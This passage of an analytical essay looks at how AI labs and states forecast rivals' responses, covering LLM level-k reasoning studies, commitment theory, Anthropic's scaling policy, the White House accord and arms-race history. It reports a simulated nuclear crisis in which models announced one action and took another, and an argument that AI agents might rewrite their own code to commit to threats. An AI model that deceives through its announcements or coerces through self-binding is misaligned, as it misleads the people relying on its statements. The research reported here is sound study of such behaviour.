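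The models did much worse when they had to work out a rival's level from 30 of its past choices. Even when those choices contained little noise, accuracy was 80% to 91% in the modified 11–20 game, 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction where losers also pay, and below 3% in a bargaining game. A model that can reason nine steps against a rival whose level it knows may therefore be little help with a real rival, whose level it would have to infer.

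The models' mistakes against non-strategic rivals are the most relevant to forecasting. The task required only one best response. The models correctly stated what the rival would do, but then went several steps past the right answer. They did better when their written reasoning considered what the rival expected of them, but this comparison between trials doesn't show that such reasoning caused the improvement.

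A simulated population of models can also have the wrong mix of reasoning depths. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. In the two-thirds guessing game, each size's guesses clustered at one or two numbers instead of spreading across levels as people's do. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, widened the clusters but did not produce the missing levels. Pooling models with different settings came closer to the human spread.

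The largest of these models guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but exactly two steps from 100, because two thirds of 100 is 66.7 and two thirds of that is 44.4. The guess could therefore come from a model that barely reasons or from one that starts at 100 and takes two steps.

Teo also had the models play a game in which group members each decide how much to pay into a shared fund. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round over ten rounds, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level that suits the type of game and keep to it. These models are small and date from 2024, so the result may not apply to stronger ones. Teo cites another study in which more capable models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people. Among such people, the winning number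 would be about 24.5, and the models would lose to a person who had reasoned two steps.

A model might also improve with experience without reasoning about its rivals. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, had 50 copies of a model decide whether to join a project that was worth more to each member when others joined. The equilibrium number of members depended only on the current price, so the researchers could keep the same six prices and change only their order. A model that reasoned about the others should do equally well in any order, while one that extended past trends should do better when prices moved steadily.

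In the version where members affected each other only weakly, GPT-5 typically missed the equilibrium by 6.2 members when prices were rising and it had no history, and by 0.8 when it had three rounds of history. When prices swung up and down by less each time, history cut the error from 15.9 to 7.3, no better than in a separate test without history. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly extrapolating.

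Their results are less clear than that. When the swings grew instead of shrinking, seeing past prices still cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3, even though there was no steady trend to follow. Models that saw no history couldn't have known the order of the prices, yet their error ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across the orders. That much variation makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from the loss of a trend. Still, the errors were smallest with steady trends, so a forecaster should at least test whether a model stays accurate when a rival breaks its pattern.

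Reasoning depth is also a poor guide to which equilibrium a model will favour. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-player scenarios, such as military escalation and election manipulation. The models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39% of cases. In the stag hunts, Gemini 3 Flash chose that action 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%. Both actions can be best responses in a stag hunt, so a model that picks the worse one may have reasoned just as many steps ahead.

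### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

The games so far have short rules and known payoffs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so each had to choose without seeing the other's action.

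Payne placed the actions on a scale that rises to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models often described their rivals perceptively. Claude, for example, correctly described GPT-5.2 as tending to do less than it threatened.

The same pattern misled GPT-5.2's rivals when the crisis had a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other two models without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one.

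These failures seem to come from basing forecasts on how the rival had behaved when it still had time to recover, rather than from reasoning too few steps. The models had already considered what their rival believed and intended. Near a deadline, a losing side has little left to protect by showing restraint. An analyst who asked how the rival's payoffs would change on the final turn might have made a better forecast with one step of reasoning than the models did with several.

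The models also tended to assume that rivals thought as they did, an error Payne calls projection. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions. GPT-5.2 took this for poor self-control and missed the possibility that it was deliberate. Projection makes a model start from the wrong level 0, and every later step builds on that mistake.

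The evidence is limited to 21 games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have changed the models' behaviour. The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, which is how both of GPT-5.2's strikes became all-out war. No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the available actions were concessions. Real governments do make concessions, so forecasts that work between these models may not work between governments.

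### When advisers reason further than officials

Suppose a government asks an AI model what a rival state will do. If the model can reason through ten steps and the rival's leaders take one or two, the model's extra ability helps only if it stops at the right point. If it assumes that the leaders reason as far as it does, it will predict moves that they never considered. The overshooting that Zhang and Sarkar found against simple rivals would be a serious fault in an adviser.

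Even an adviser that judges the rival's depth correctly has to allow for the other side's advisers. Consider the two-thirds game again, with a large group in which unadvised people guess 36.7 on average. Suppose the advised players all know how many others have advice and respond to it correctly. Their best guess is:

| Share of players with advice | Best guess for them |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 24.5 |
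| Half | 18.3 |
| 90% | 6.1 |
| All | 0 |

So the equilibrium guess of 0 is right only when everyone has advice. If a tenth of the players guess without it, the best guess is still about 6.

The effect of unadvised players depends on the response slope. Suppose that many labs each respond to the average pace, and that half of them have no adviser and stay one unit above equilibrium. If the slope is +0.9, the advised labs go 0.82 above equilibrium, because they do best by staying close to the others, and the average is 0.91 above equilibrium. If the slope is −0.9, the advised labs go 0.31 below equilibrium, and the average is only 0.34 above it. Good advice for half the labs therefore brings the average much closer to equilibrium when labs offset one another than when they copy one another.

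Officials may also ignore the advice. Suppose the slope between two labs is −0.9, as before, and the rival's leaders would take one step on their own, which puts them at −0.9. Their adviser takes one more step and recommends +0.81. If they are equally likely to follow the advice or overrule it, the average forecast is about −0.05, and any one decision is equally likely to be positive or negative. An analyst who knew exactly how deeply both the leaders and the adviser reason still couldn't say whether the rival will speed up or slow down, so it would be more useful to find out who makes the final decision.

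## Ending the chain by moving first or binding oneself

Many arguments about rivals treat a choice by the speaker's own side as if it were a forecast. In "we slow down, they fill the gap, and then we speed up again", the second step predicts what the rival will do, but the third is a choice the speaker's side has yet to make. If that side can settle the choice in advance, and the rival knows it has, only the first move and the rival's response remain.

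In the first two-lab example, A cut its pace from 5 to 4, B raised its pace to 5.5, and A sped up again. If A binds itself to stay at 4, the responses end there, and risk settles at 9.5 instead of 9.6. In the seven-flip example, A kept slowing down as B pulled ahead, and risk rose by 2. If A had fixed its pace after the first cut, risk would have risen by only 0.2. In both examples, binding doesn't change whether A's cut raises or lowers risk, because that depends on B's response, but A no longer has to predict its own later decisions.

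### A leader and a follower

Commitment can also change which first move is best. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product at a price of 1 − x − y, where x is A's output and y is B's, and neither has any costs. A's best response is (1 − y)/2, and B's is (1 − x)/2. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Suppose A commits to an output x first and B sees it. A knows B will produce (1 − x)/2, so A's profit is x(1 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 1/2. B then produces 1/4. A's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.125, B's falls from 0.111 to 0.063, and total output rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

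Customers gain from A's commitment because it lowers the price. But if x and y are how fast two labs work and their total represents risk, the commitment helps A and harms everyone else.

A gains only if it can't change its output later. Once B has settled on 1/4, A's best response is 3/8. If B expected A to cut back to 3/8, B would produce 5/16, A would then want to produce 11/32, and the chain would converge to 1/3 again.

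According to *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment works only if the rival can observe it and its maker can't reverse it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates irreversibility with a trucking company choosing which of two markets to enter. One market has a railway that spent $20 million on track, and the other has an incumbent trucking company that spent $20 million on trucks. The railway and the incumbent trucking company have the same running costs, but the railway can't recover its money by leaving, so it will stay whether or not a competitor arrives. The incumbent trucking company can sell its trucks. A lab that stops training but keeps its chips is more like the incumbent trucking company, because it can start again whenever it likes.

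### When to be tough and when to be soft

In 1984 the economists Drew Fudenberg (later one of the two economists behind the pacing model) and Jean Tirole worked out when a firm gains by committing to be tough. An investment makes a firm tough if it leads the firm to compete harder later, and soft if it leads the firm to compete less hard. If the rival is going to stay in the market, the rule is:

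| | Actions are substitutes | Actions are complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tough** | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("puppy dog") |
| **Investment makes the firm soft** | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

The firm wants to look tough in the left-hand column, because its rival will then compete less aggressively, and soft in the right-hand column, because its rival will be soft in return. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* gives the example of a top dog that enters a market on a large scale so that Sony stays out, and a fat cat that enters with a small capacity so that Sony doesn't feel threatened.

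A firm that wants to keep its rival out altogether should instead be tough in both columns. *Strategic Pre-Commitment* (Munoz-Garcia, 2017) describes an established firm that invests so heavily in capacity that a newcomer would lose money by entering, and so stays out.

The firm that produced 1/2 in the example above was a top dog. A country in the earlier arms race can gain by being a puppy dog. Each country's best response there is 2 + y/3, where y is its rival's units, and both end up with 3 units. Suppose a country with x units gains x(2 + y/3) − x²/2 from its own arms and loses 4.5 for each unit its rival holds. When the countries choose at the same time, each gets −9. If A can commit first, it does best by holding 1.5 units. B then chooses 2.5, and total arms fall from 6 to 4. A's payoff improves to −8.1 and B's to −3.6.

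B gains much more than A does, so each country would rather let the other disarm first, and both may wait. Even so, A's self-interest leads to less danger here, whereas it led to more in the output example. A lab that thinks only of its own position will want to commit to speed if rival labs fill gaps, and to restraint if they copy.

Von Ungern-Sternberg pointed out in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* that the rule has an unstated assumption that the commitment doesn't directly change how the rival would respond to any given action. Without that assumption, the neat division between complements and substitutes fails. Suppose B fills half of any gap, so a one-unit cut by A would normally make B speed up by 0.5. If A's announcement also convinces B that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, B might want to go 0.7 slower at every pace of A's. B would then end up 0.2 slower, even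 though the labs' paces are still substitutes.

### Stopping if the other side stops

A lab can tie its action to its rival's instead of fixing it in advance. In the earlier game where two labs go slow or fast, each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast. But that reasoning holds A's action fixed while B chooses. Suppose A can see B's pace before choosing its own, and promises to match it. B then goes slow, because it prefers both labs going slow (ranked 3) to both going fast (ranked 2).

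A promise has no effect if everyone can see that its maker would do better to break it. A's promise is believable because A prefers to go slow if B is slow (4 beats 3) and fast if B is fast (2 beats 1). B, by contrast, has a reason to cheat, because its favourite outcome is to go fast while A goes slow. If A had the same temptation, it would need something like a contract or a law to make B believe its promise.

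The order of moves also matters. If A had to choose first and could not change its choice, B would go fast either way, so A would go fast too. In this game, the lab that is keener on restraint does better by promising to follow than by leading. Irving's plan combines the two by having a lab pause alone and resume if nobody follows. B gets its favourite outcome while A waits, but knows that the wait will end and that it will then have to choose between both labs going slow and both going fast.

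How quickly A has to catch B depends on how long the promise has left to run. Suppose the rankings are also monthly payoffs, and both labs go fast for good once A finds out that B has cheated. By cheating, B gains one unit a month until A notices and loses one unit a month afterwards, so B comes out ahead if A takes more than half of the remaining time to notice. Inspections that take three months to detect cheating are therefore good enough with 12 months left, but not with four.

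If A expects B to cheat near the end of a promised slowdown, A will speed up first. That gives B a reason to cheat even earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat until neither lab keeps the promise at all. An open-ended promise avoids this problem, but it's hard to make one if both labs expect the race to end. Inspectors would also have to show that B's slowdown is continuing, including at undeclared sites, because evidence of a past slowdown is of little use if B can quickly restart.

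Amodei said he could extend Anthropic's six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). On those terms, a rival can't lengthen the delay by slowing down too. Rivals can see part of the delay, however. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anyone would notice a new release, but a new training run is much easier to hide.

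### A race to commit

If committing first is an advantage, both sides may try it. When both firms in the output example commit to producing 1/2 without seeing each other's decision, total output is 1, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems might fall into a trap like this. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect the threat to work, and they give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that binds itself first can therefore dictate terms to one that binds itself later. The order depends on whether an agent learns about the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time.

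One of his examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Suppose a driver gets 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −10 for a crash, and that if both keep their wheels, both swerve and get 0. If neither can see the other's choice before deciding, a driver does better by throwing the wheel away when the other has less than a 10% chance of doing so. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each throws away the wheel 10% of the time and they crash in 1% of games.

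The risk of a crash gives both sides a reason to think for longer. But everyone shares the benefit of waiting and learning more, while each agent gains individually by committing a little earlier than the others. Kokotajlo worries that agents will therefore bind themselves before they have thought enough. An agent in this position stops reasoning because stopping early gives it an advantage, even if the next consideration would have changed its mind.

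He also described two agents that each resolve to punish bullying but define bullying differently. Suppose they are dividing a gain. A can get any amount a up to 6, and B can then get at most 6 − a/2. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives A 6 and B 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have got, so each gets 4. If A has bound itself to fight anyone who offers it less than 6, and B to fight anyone who offers it less than 4, they will fight, even though each could defend its demand as reasonable.

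Kokotajlo answered three objections:

- **Clever agents would see the danger coming.** He replied that the advantage of early commitment pushes them to decide before they are at their wisest.
- **Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people.** He replied that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that some systems might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.
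- **An agent that fell for this argument would fall for many other silly ones, and so would be harmless.** He hoped so but didn't want to rely on it.

He held these views tentatively and was not certain the problem was big. A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an agent could escape pressure by making its own commitment before working out what the other agent will do. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. This left the narrower claim that if two agents' demands overlap slightly, a well-designed commitment can stop the overlap from ending in disaster.

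Randomising is one way to do that. In the bargaining example, B could bind itself to accept A's demand for 6 only 65% of the time. A would then expect 3.9 from demanding 6, slightly less than the 4 it could have had without a fight. If A demanded 6 anyway, they would usually avoid a fight. This works only if A learns of B's rule before binding itself to demand 6, so it doesn't remove the incentive to commit early.

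### Pledges that a company can rewrite

AI companies today can undo their pledges too easily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who contrasted the more flexible new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This refers to Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Odysseus, Anthropic had kept the power to release itself from its commitment. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disagreed about whether the pledge had ever been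 unconditional, since early writing about such policies also mentioned escape clauses.

The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
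| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up its own development.

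The first commitment resembles the pacing profile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader waits until its rival catches up. The second makes caution a strategic complement, because competitors can count on Anthropic to match their care, but only if all of them are careful. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of being careful, all five will be careful only 59% of the time. The commitment therefore gives the last careless competitor the strongest incentive to become careful, and gives almost none to a competitor that expects another to stay careless.

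No commitment to delay covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation people usually mean when they argue that a rival would fill the gap. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to pause.

Outsiders would also find it hard to spot a breach, because Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. Changes to the policy are easier to see because Anthropic has to publish them by the day they take effect. The board has to approve them after consulting the trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic amended the policy four times between February and July 2026, so a rival can find out what it promises today but can't rely on the same promise next year.

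A law would be harder to undo. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules under which the government could block a dangerous model. He also warned that legislation is much harder to change than voluntary frameworks, which companies can adapt as they learn. In Anthropic's experience, 95% of the work of complying with a rigid list of safeguards could go to requirements that turned out to matter very little. That rigidity is a real drawback, but it would also make the promise believable to a rival. A law would also bind the company's American competitors, so they would not be free to fill the gap, but it would not bind Chinese competitors.

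### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Executives signed for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies should adopt under the accord: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

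The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. The text allows for later laws, and its signatories and supporters already interpret it differently. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

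Some breaches would now be visible. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Outsiders could check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they might not learn what the auditor found, because under the accord auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

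None of the four layers limits how fast a company trains its models, so the accord doesn't stop anyone from filling a gap. It may change a smaller response, since a company that pays for audits has less reason to fear that its rivals will save money by skipping them. The auditors could also support a conditional promise to slow down if companies let them tell competitors whether a training run had stopped.

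### Washington and Beijing

After the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two sides respond to an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either side builds. If an AI system from one country broke into computers in the other, a quick and believable explanation could stop the victim from treating the break-in as an attack. But a government that preferred to hide an incident could choose not to call, and the other might never find out.

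Trump also made it harder to argue that American restraint would lead to Chinese restraint. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected these calls despite the progress at the summit.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Even a signed agreement would be hard to verify, because an inspector examining a weapon after an attack could not easily tell whether a person had approved its target. If both governments kept to the agreement, each would have less reason to fear that the other's machines might start a war by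 themselves. But both could still develop AI as fast as they liked, so an American lab that slowed down would be no surer than before how Chinese labs would respond.

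## How rivals responded to missile defence and chip export controls

Analysts have to guess how AI labs will respond to each other, but rival states have a longer record of responding to each other. In two cases, missile defence in the 1960s and American controls on AI chips since 2022, people publicly predicted how a rival would respond, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

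Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, countries A and B hold x and y units of arms, which change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms, a and b, measure how strongly a country's existing arms limit its further buildup, for example because of their cost. The last terms, g and h, represent grievances that make a country arm regardless of what its rival does.

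If B's arms stayed fixed at y, A's would settle at (ky + g)/a, so A's response slope is k/a. B's is l/b. The race settles if the product of the two slopes is below 1, or equivalently if ab is greater than kl.

Suppose a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10. Then ab is 1 and kl is 0.25, and both countries settle at 20 units. If A's grievance falls from 10 to 7, A settles at 16 and B at 18, so B disarms a little even though its own grievance hasn't changed. If k and l are 1.2 instead, kl is 1.44 and the race never settles. With the original grievances, if both countries start at 20 units, each has about 140 after five years, and their arms keep growing faster.

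Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that a third country can upset a stable pair. If each of three countries has a slope of 0.6 towards each of the others, any two of them would settle without the third, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is less than 1. All three together would not settle, because a one-unit rise by both rivals would lead each country to raise its own level by 1.2.

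Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The equations leave out the anticipation that makes chains of reasoning about rivals so long.

### Why reaction terms are hard to measure

Richardson compared his model with military spending by the two opposing alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But if each alliance had raised its spending by 10% a year for domestic reasons, spending would also have grown exponentially and in step. Two countries that both respond to a third would produce the same pattern. Smith calls this an identification problem, because very different models predict the same data.

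A researcher also has to decide what x and y measure. They could be spending, spending as a share of the economy, or numbers of warheads, and the results can depend on the choice, or even on the exchange rate used to compare budgets. A country's arms last year usually predict its arms this year very well, which leaves little for the rival's arms to explain. If a test finds no reaction, the model may be wrong, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong measure or time lag. A researcher can also keep trying different choices until the results confirm what they already believed.

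The best evidence for a stable Richardson process came from India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' spending was linked over the long run but did not follow Richardson's pattern. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) modelled the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending.

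Dunne and Smith (2007) concluded in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* that reaction terms, which measure how much one country's military spending responds to another's, are unlikely to stay constant over time. They also concluded that researchers can't study two countries without considering the wider strategic situation. They still see some use in averages across many countries, which can show how much one country's spending typically raises its neighbours'. An analyst could learn from such an average that rivals usually respond, but it would be a weak guide to what a particular rival will do after its technology or government changes.

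### McNamara's prediction

In the mid-1960s the United States had to decide whether to build a system that could shoot down Soviet missiles. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written late in 1966, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised against defending American cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He wrote that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" by adding offensive missiles. He assumed that each side needed to be sure it could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so each would restore that ability if the other's defences weakened it.

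Suppose the Soviet Union wants 400 warheads to be able to reach their targets, and an American system can stop 200. If the Soviet Union adds 200 warheads, 400 can get through again, so both sides have spent money and the possible damage is unchanged. McNamara expected two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30–40 billion and leave neither better off. He also told Congress that the Soviet Union could offset a defence for substantially less than the United States would spend to build it.

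In June 1967 McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". Kosygin answered that a defensive system was "intended not for killing people but for saving human lives". He evidently didn't share McNamara's view that such systems were dangerous, and the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow.

In a public speech in September, McNamara said that a heavy American system would strongly motivate the Soviets to cancel out its advantage, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He also announced a lighter system to defend against China. He sounded surer of the Soviet response than he had earlier, when, according to *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, he worried that great uncertainty about it dominated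 the whole problem of limiting damage from an attack.

George Rathjens, a professor at MIT and former defence official, supported the argument in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969). He thought reactions were often premature or exaggerated, and that recent decisions by the two governments might make both countries less secure. An exaggerated reaction would make the defence worse than useless. If the Soviet Union in the example added 300 warheads instead of 200, 500 could get through, 100 more than before.

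### What happened after the treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. The United States shut its only site in 1976. Rathjens and others had predicted that both sides would have much less reason to add missiles if there were no defences to overcome.

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) report in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* that the Soviet Union still increased its strategic warheads from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. They quote Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, on the Soviets: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

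The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea of a simple spiral in 1974. If American fear had been driving the arms race, American forecasts should have exaggerated Soviet plans. But as Trachtenberg and colleagues recount, he found that the United States had tended to underestimate how fast the Soviet Union would deploy its forces. McNamara's own memorandum contains an example. In November 1965 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 300–360 of its two newest types of long-range missile by mid-1968, but a year later the estimate was 450–540.

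But the same memorandum shows that a low forecast doesn't rule out an overreaction. McNamara noted that the United States had based its defence programme on a "higher than expected" case, and that Soviet deployment had not exceeded it. So American planners had prepared for more missiles than their intelligence agencies forecast. To judge whether they overreacted, a historian would have to compare Soviet forces with the case the planners used.

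The Soviet build-up is also weaker evidence against McNamara than it appears. He predicted that the Soviet Union would build more if the United States built defences, but the United States gave up its defences and the Soviet Union built more. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union would have had 13,000 warheads if it had faced an American system, instead of the 10,000 it built. McNamara would then have been right about the direction of the response, and the 10,000 would have had other causes. The build-up does count heavily against the separate prediction that removing defences would stop it.

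Some evidence suggests that McNamara was wrong to expect American missile defences to increase the number of Soviet warheads. According to Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet defence official, the ABM Treaty seems to have allowed the Soviet Union more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had. Without a costly competition in defences, it could spend more on missiles. If this effect was large enough, American defences would have reduced the number of Soviet warheads. Nobody can observe how many the Soviet Union would have built in that case, so whether defences would have raised or lowered the number remains in dispute.

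Trachtenberg and colleagues argue for modernising American forces, and they rely partly on interviews with former officials, many of whom had worked on the programmes they discuss. But they don't deny that the two sides influenced each other. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviets responded to advances in American technology, but that the needs of the Soviet arms industry mainly determined how many weapons they built. An analyst who asked only whether the Soviets would respond would miss that difference.

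### Responses to moves that never came

American officials decided against building a large missile defence system because they expected the Soviet Union to react to it. Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said the system McNamara had announced could look like the start of a full defence against the Soviet Union, and the administration redesigned it to protect missile silos instead of cities.

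The United States was also responding to Soviet defences that barely existed. The system around Moscow was due to have 96 launchers by 1970–71, but McNamara wrote that the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would have some defence around their major cities by the early 1970s. His measures included a new land-based missile, Minuteman III, with three warheads that could each hit a different target. The missile had already entered service when the treaty ruled out a nationwide Soviet defence.

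A researcher who looked for American responses in the years after each Soviet move would find that the United States had deployed its warheads before the move. The researcher might conclude that the United States wasn't responding to Soviet defences, or even that Soviet planners were responding to American missiles. Tests of Richardson's equations have the same problem whenever governments act on forecasts.

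A response to an expected move can also be irreversible. A government that builds missiles to overcome a future defence won't necessarily scrap them if the defence is cancelled. In Richardson's model, a fall in B's arms eventually leads to a fall in A's, but in the missile case the two governments kept the extra warheads after settling the question of defences.

The delay before a rival responded also mattered. McNamara acknowledged that even a limited system might reduce American deaths in the early 1970s if the Soviets didn't react immediately. Suppose the system in the earlier example stops 200 warheads from the start, and the Soviet Union takes four years to add 300. For those four years, 200 fewer warheads can get through than without the system, but after that 100 more can. Someone who measured correctly would therefore call the system a success after three years and a failure after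 five.

### Chip controls, rung by rung

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The usual argument about these controls is a deliberation ladder. The controls leave Chinese labs with less computing power, so the American lead grows. But the shortage pushes China to smuggle chips, make its own and use what it has more efficiently, so the lead shrinks. Washington can then close the loopholes, and Beijing can retaliate.

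The quickest effect of the export controls was to reduce China's computing power, but they never cut it off completely. The American chip company Nvidia designed slower versions for China that met the limits, and the Commerce Department took a year to ban them. Chinese companies could also rent the chips they couldn't buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. They used data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. A Biden administration rule would have limited the global flow of chips, but in early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips then went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

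Smuggling also began quickly, though its scale is very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Smuggling might therefore have replaced a trivial share of the chips China lost to the controls, or a large one.

More efficient methods took about two years to attract wide attention. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a modest number for a leading model at the time. The H800 was a slower chip that Nvidia had made for China. It is hard to tell how much of DeepSeek's efficiency was a response to the chip shortage, because every lab gains by using fewer chips. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, and if American labs adopt them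 too, Chinese models improve without closing the gap.

Making its own chips is China's slowest response and potentially its largest. In May 2024 it set up its third state semiconductor fund, worth 344 billion yuan. The first, in 2014, was about 139 billion, and the second, in 2019, was about 204 billion. If the third fund had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. On that crude comparison, the controls added about 44 billion, or 13% of the total. The comparison is doubtful because the 2019 fund came a few months after American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, so China may already have been preparing for the controls that followed.

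Investment in chipmaking also takes years to produce chips. In June 2025, almost three years after the first controls, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is only a little above the middle estimate for smuggled chips in 2024, and Huawei's chips were less powerful than Nvidia's best.

Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said that more recent US pressure could accelerate China's shift to domestic chips. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet and has reason to portray the controls as self-defeating, but Nvidia has long made a similar argument for being allowed to sell to China.

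### Washington's next moves and Beijing's

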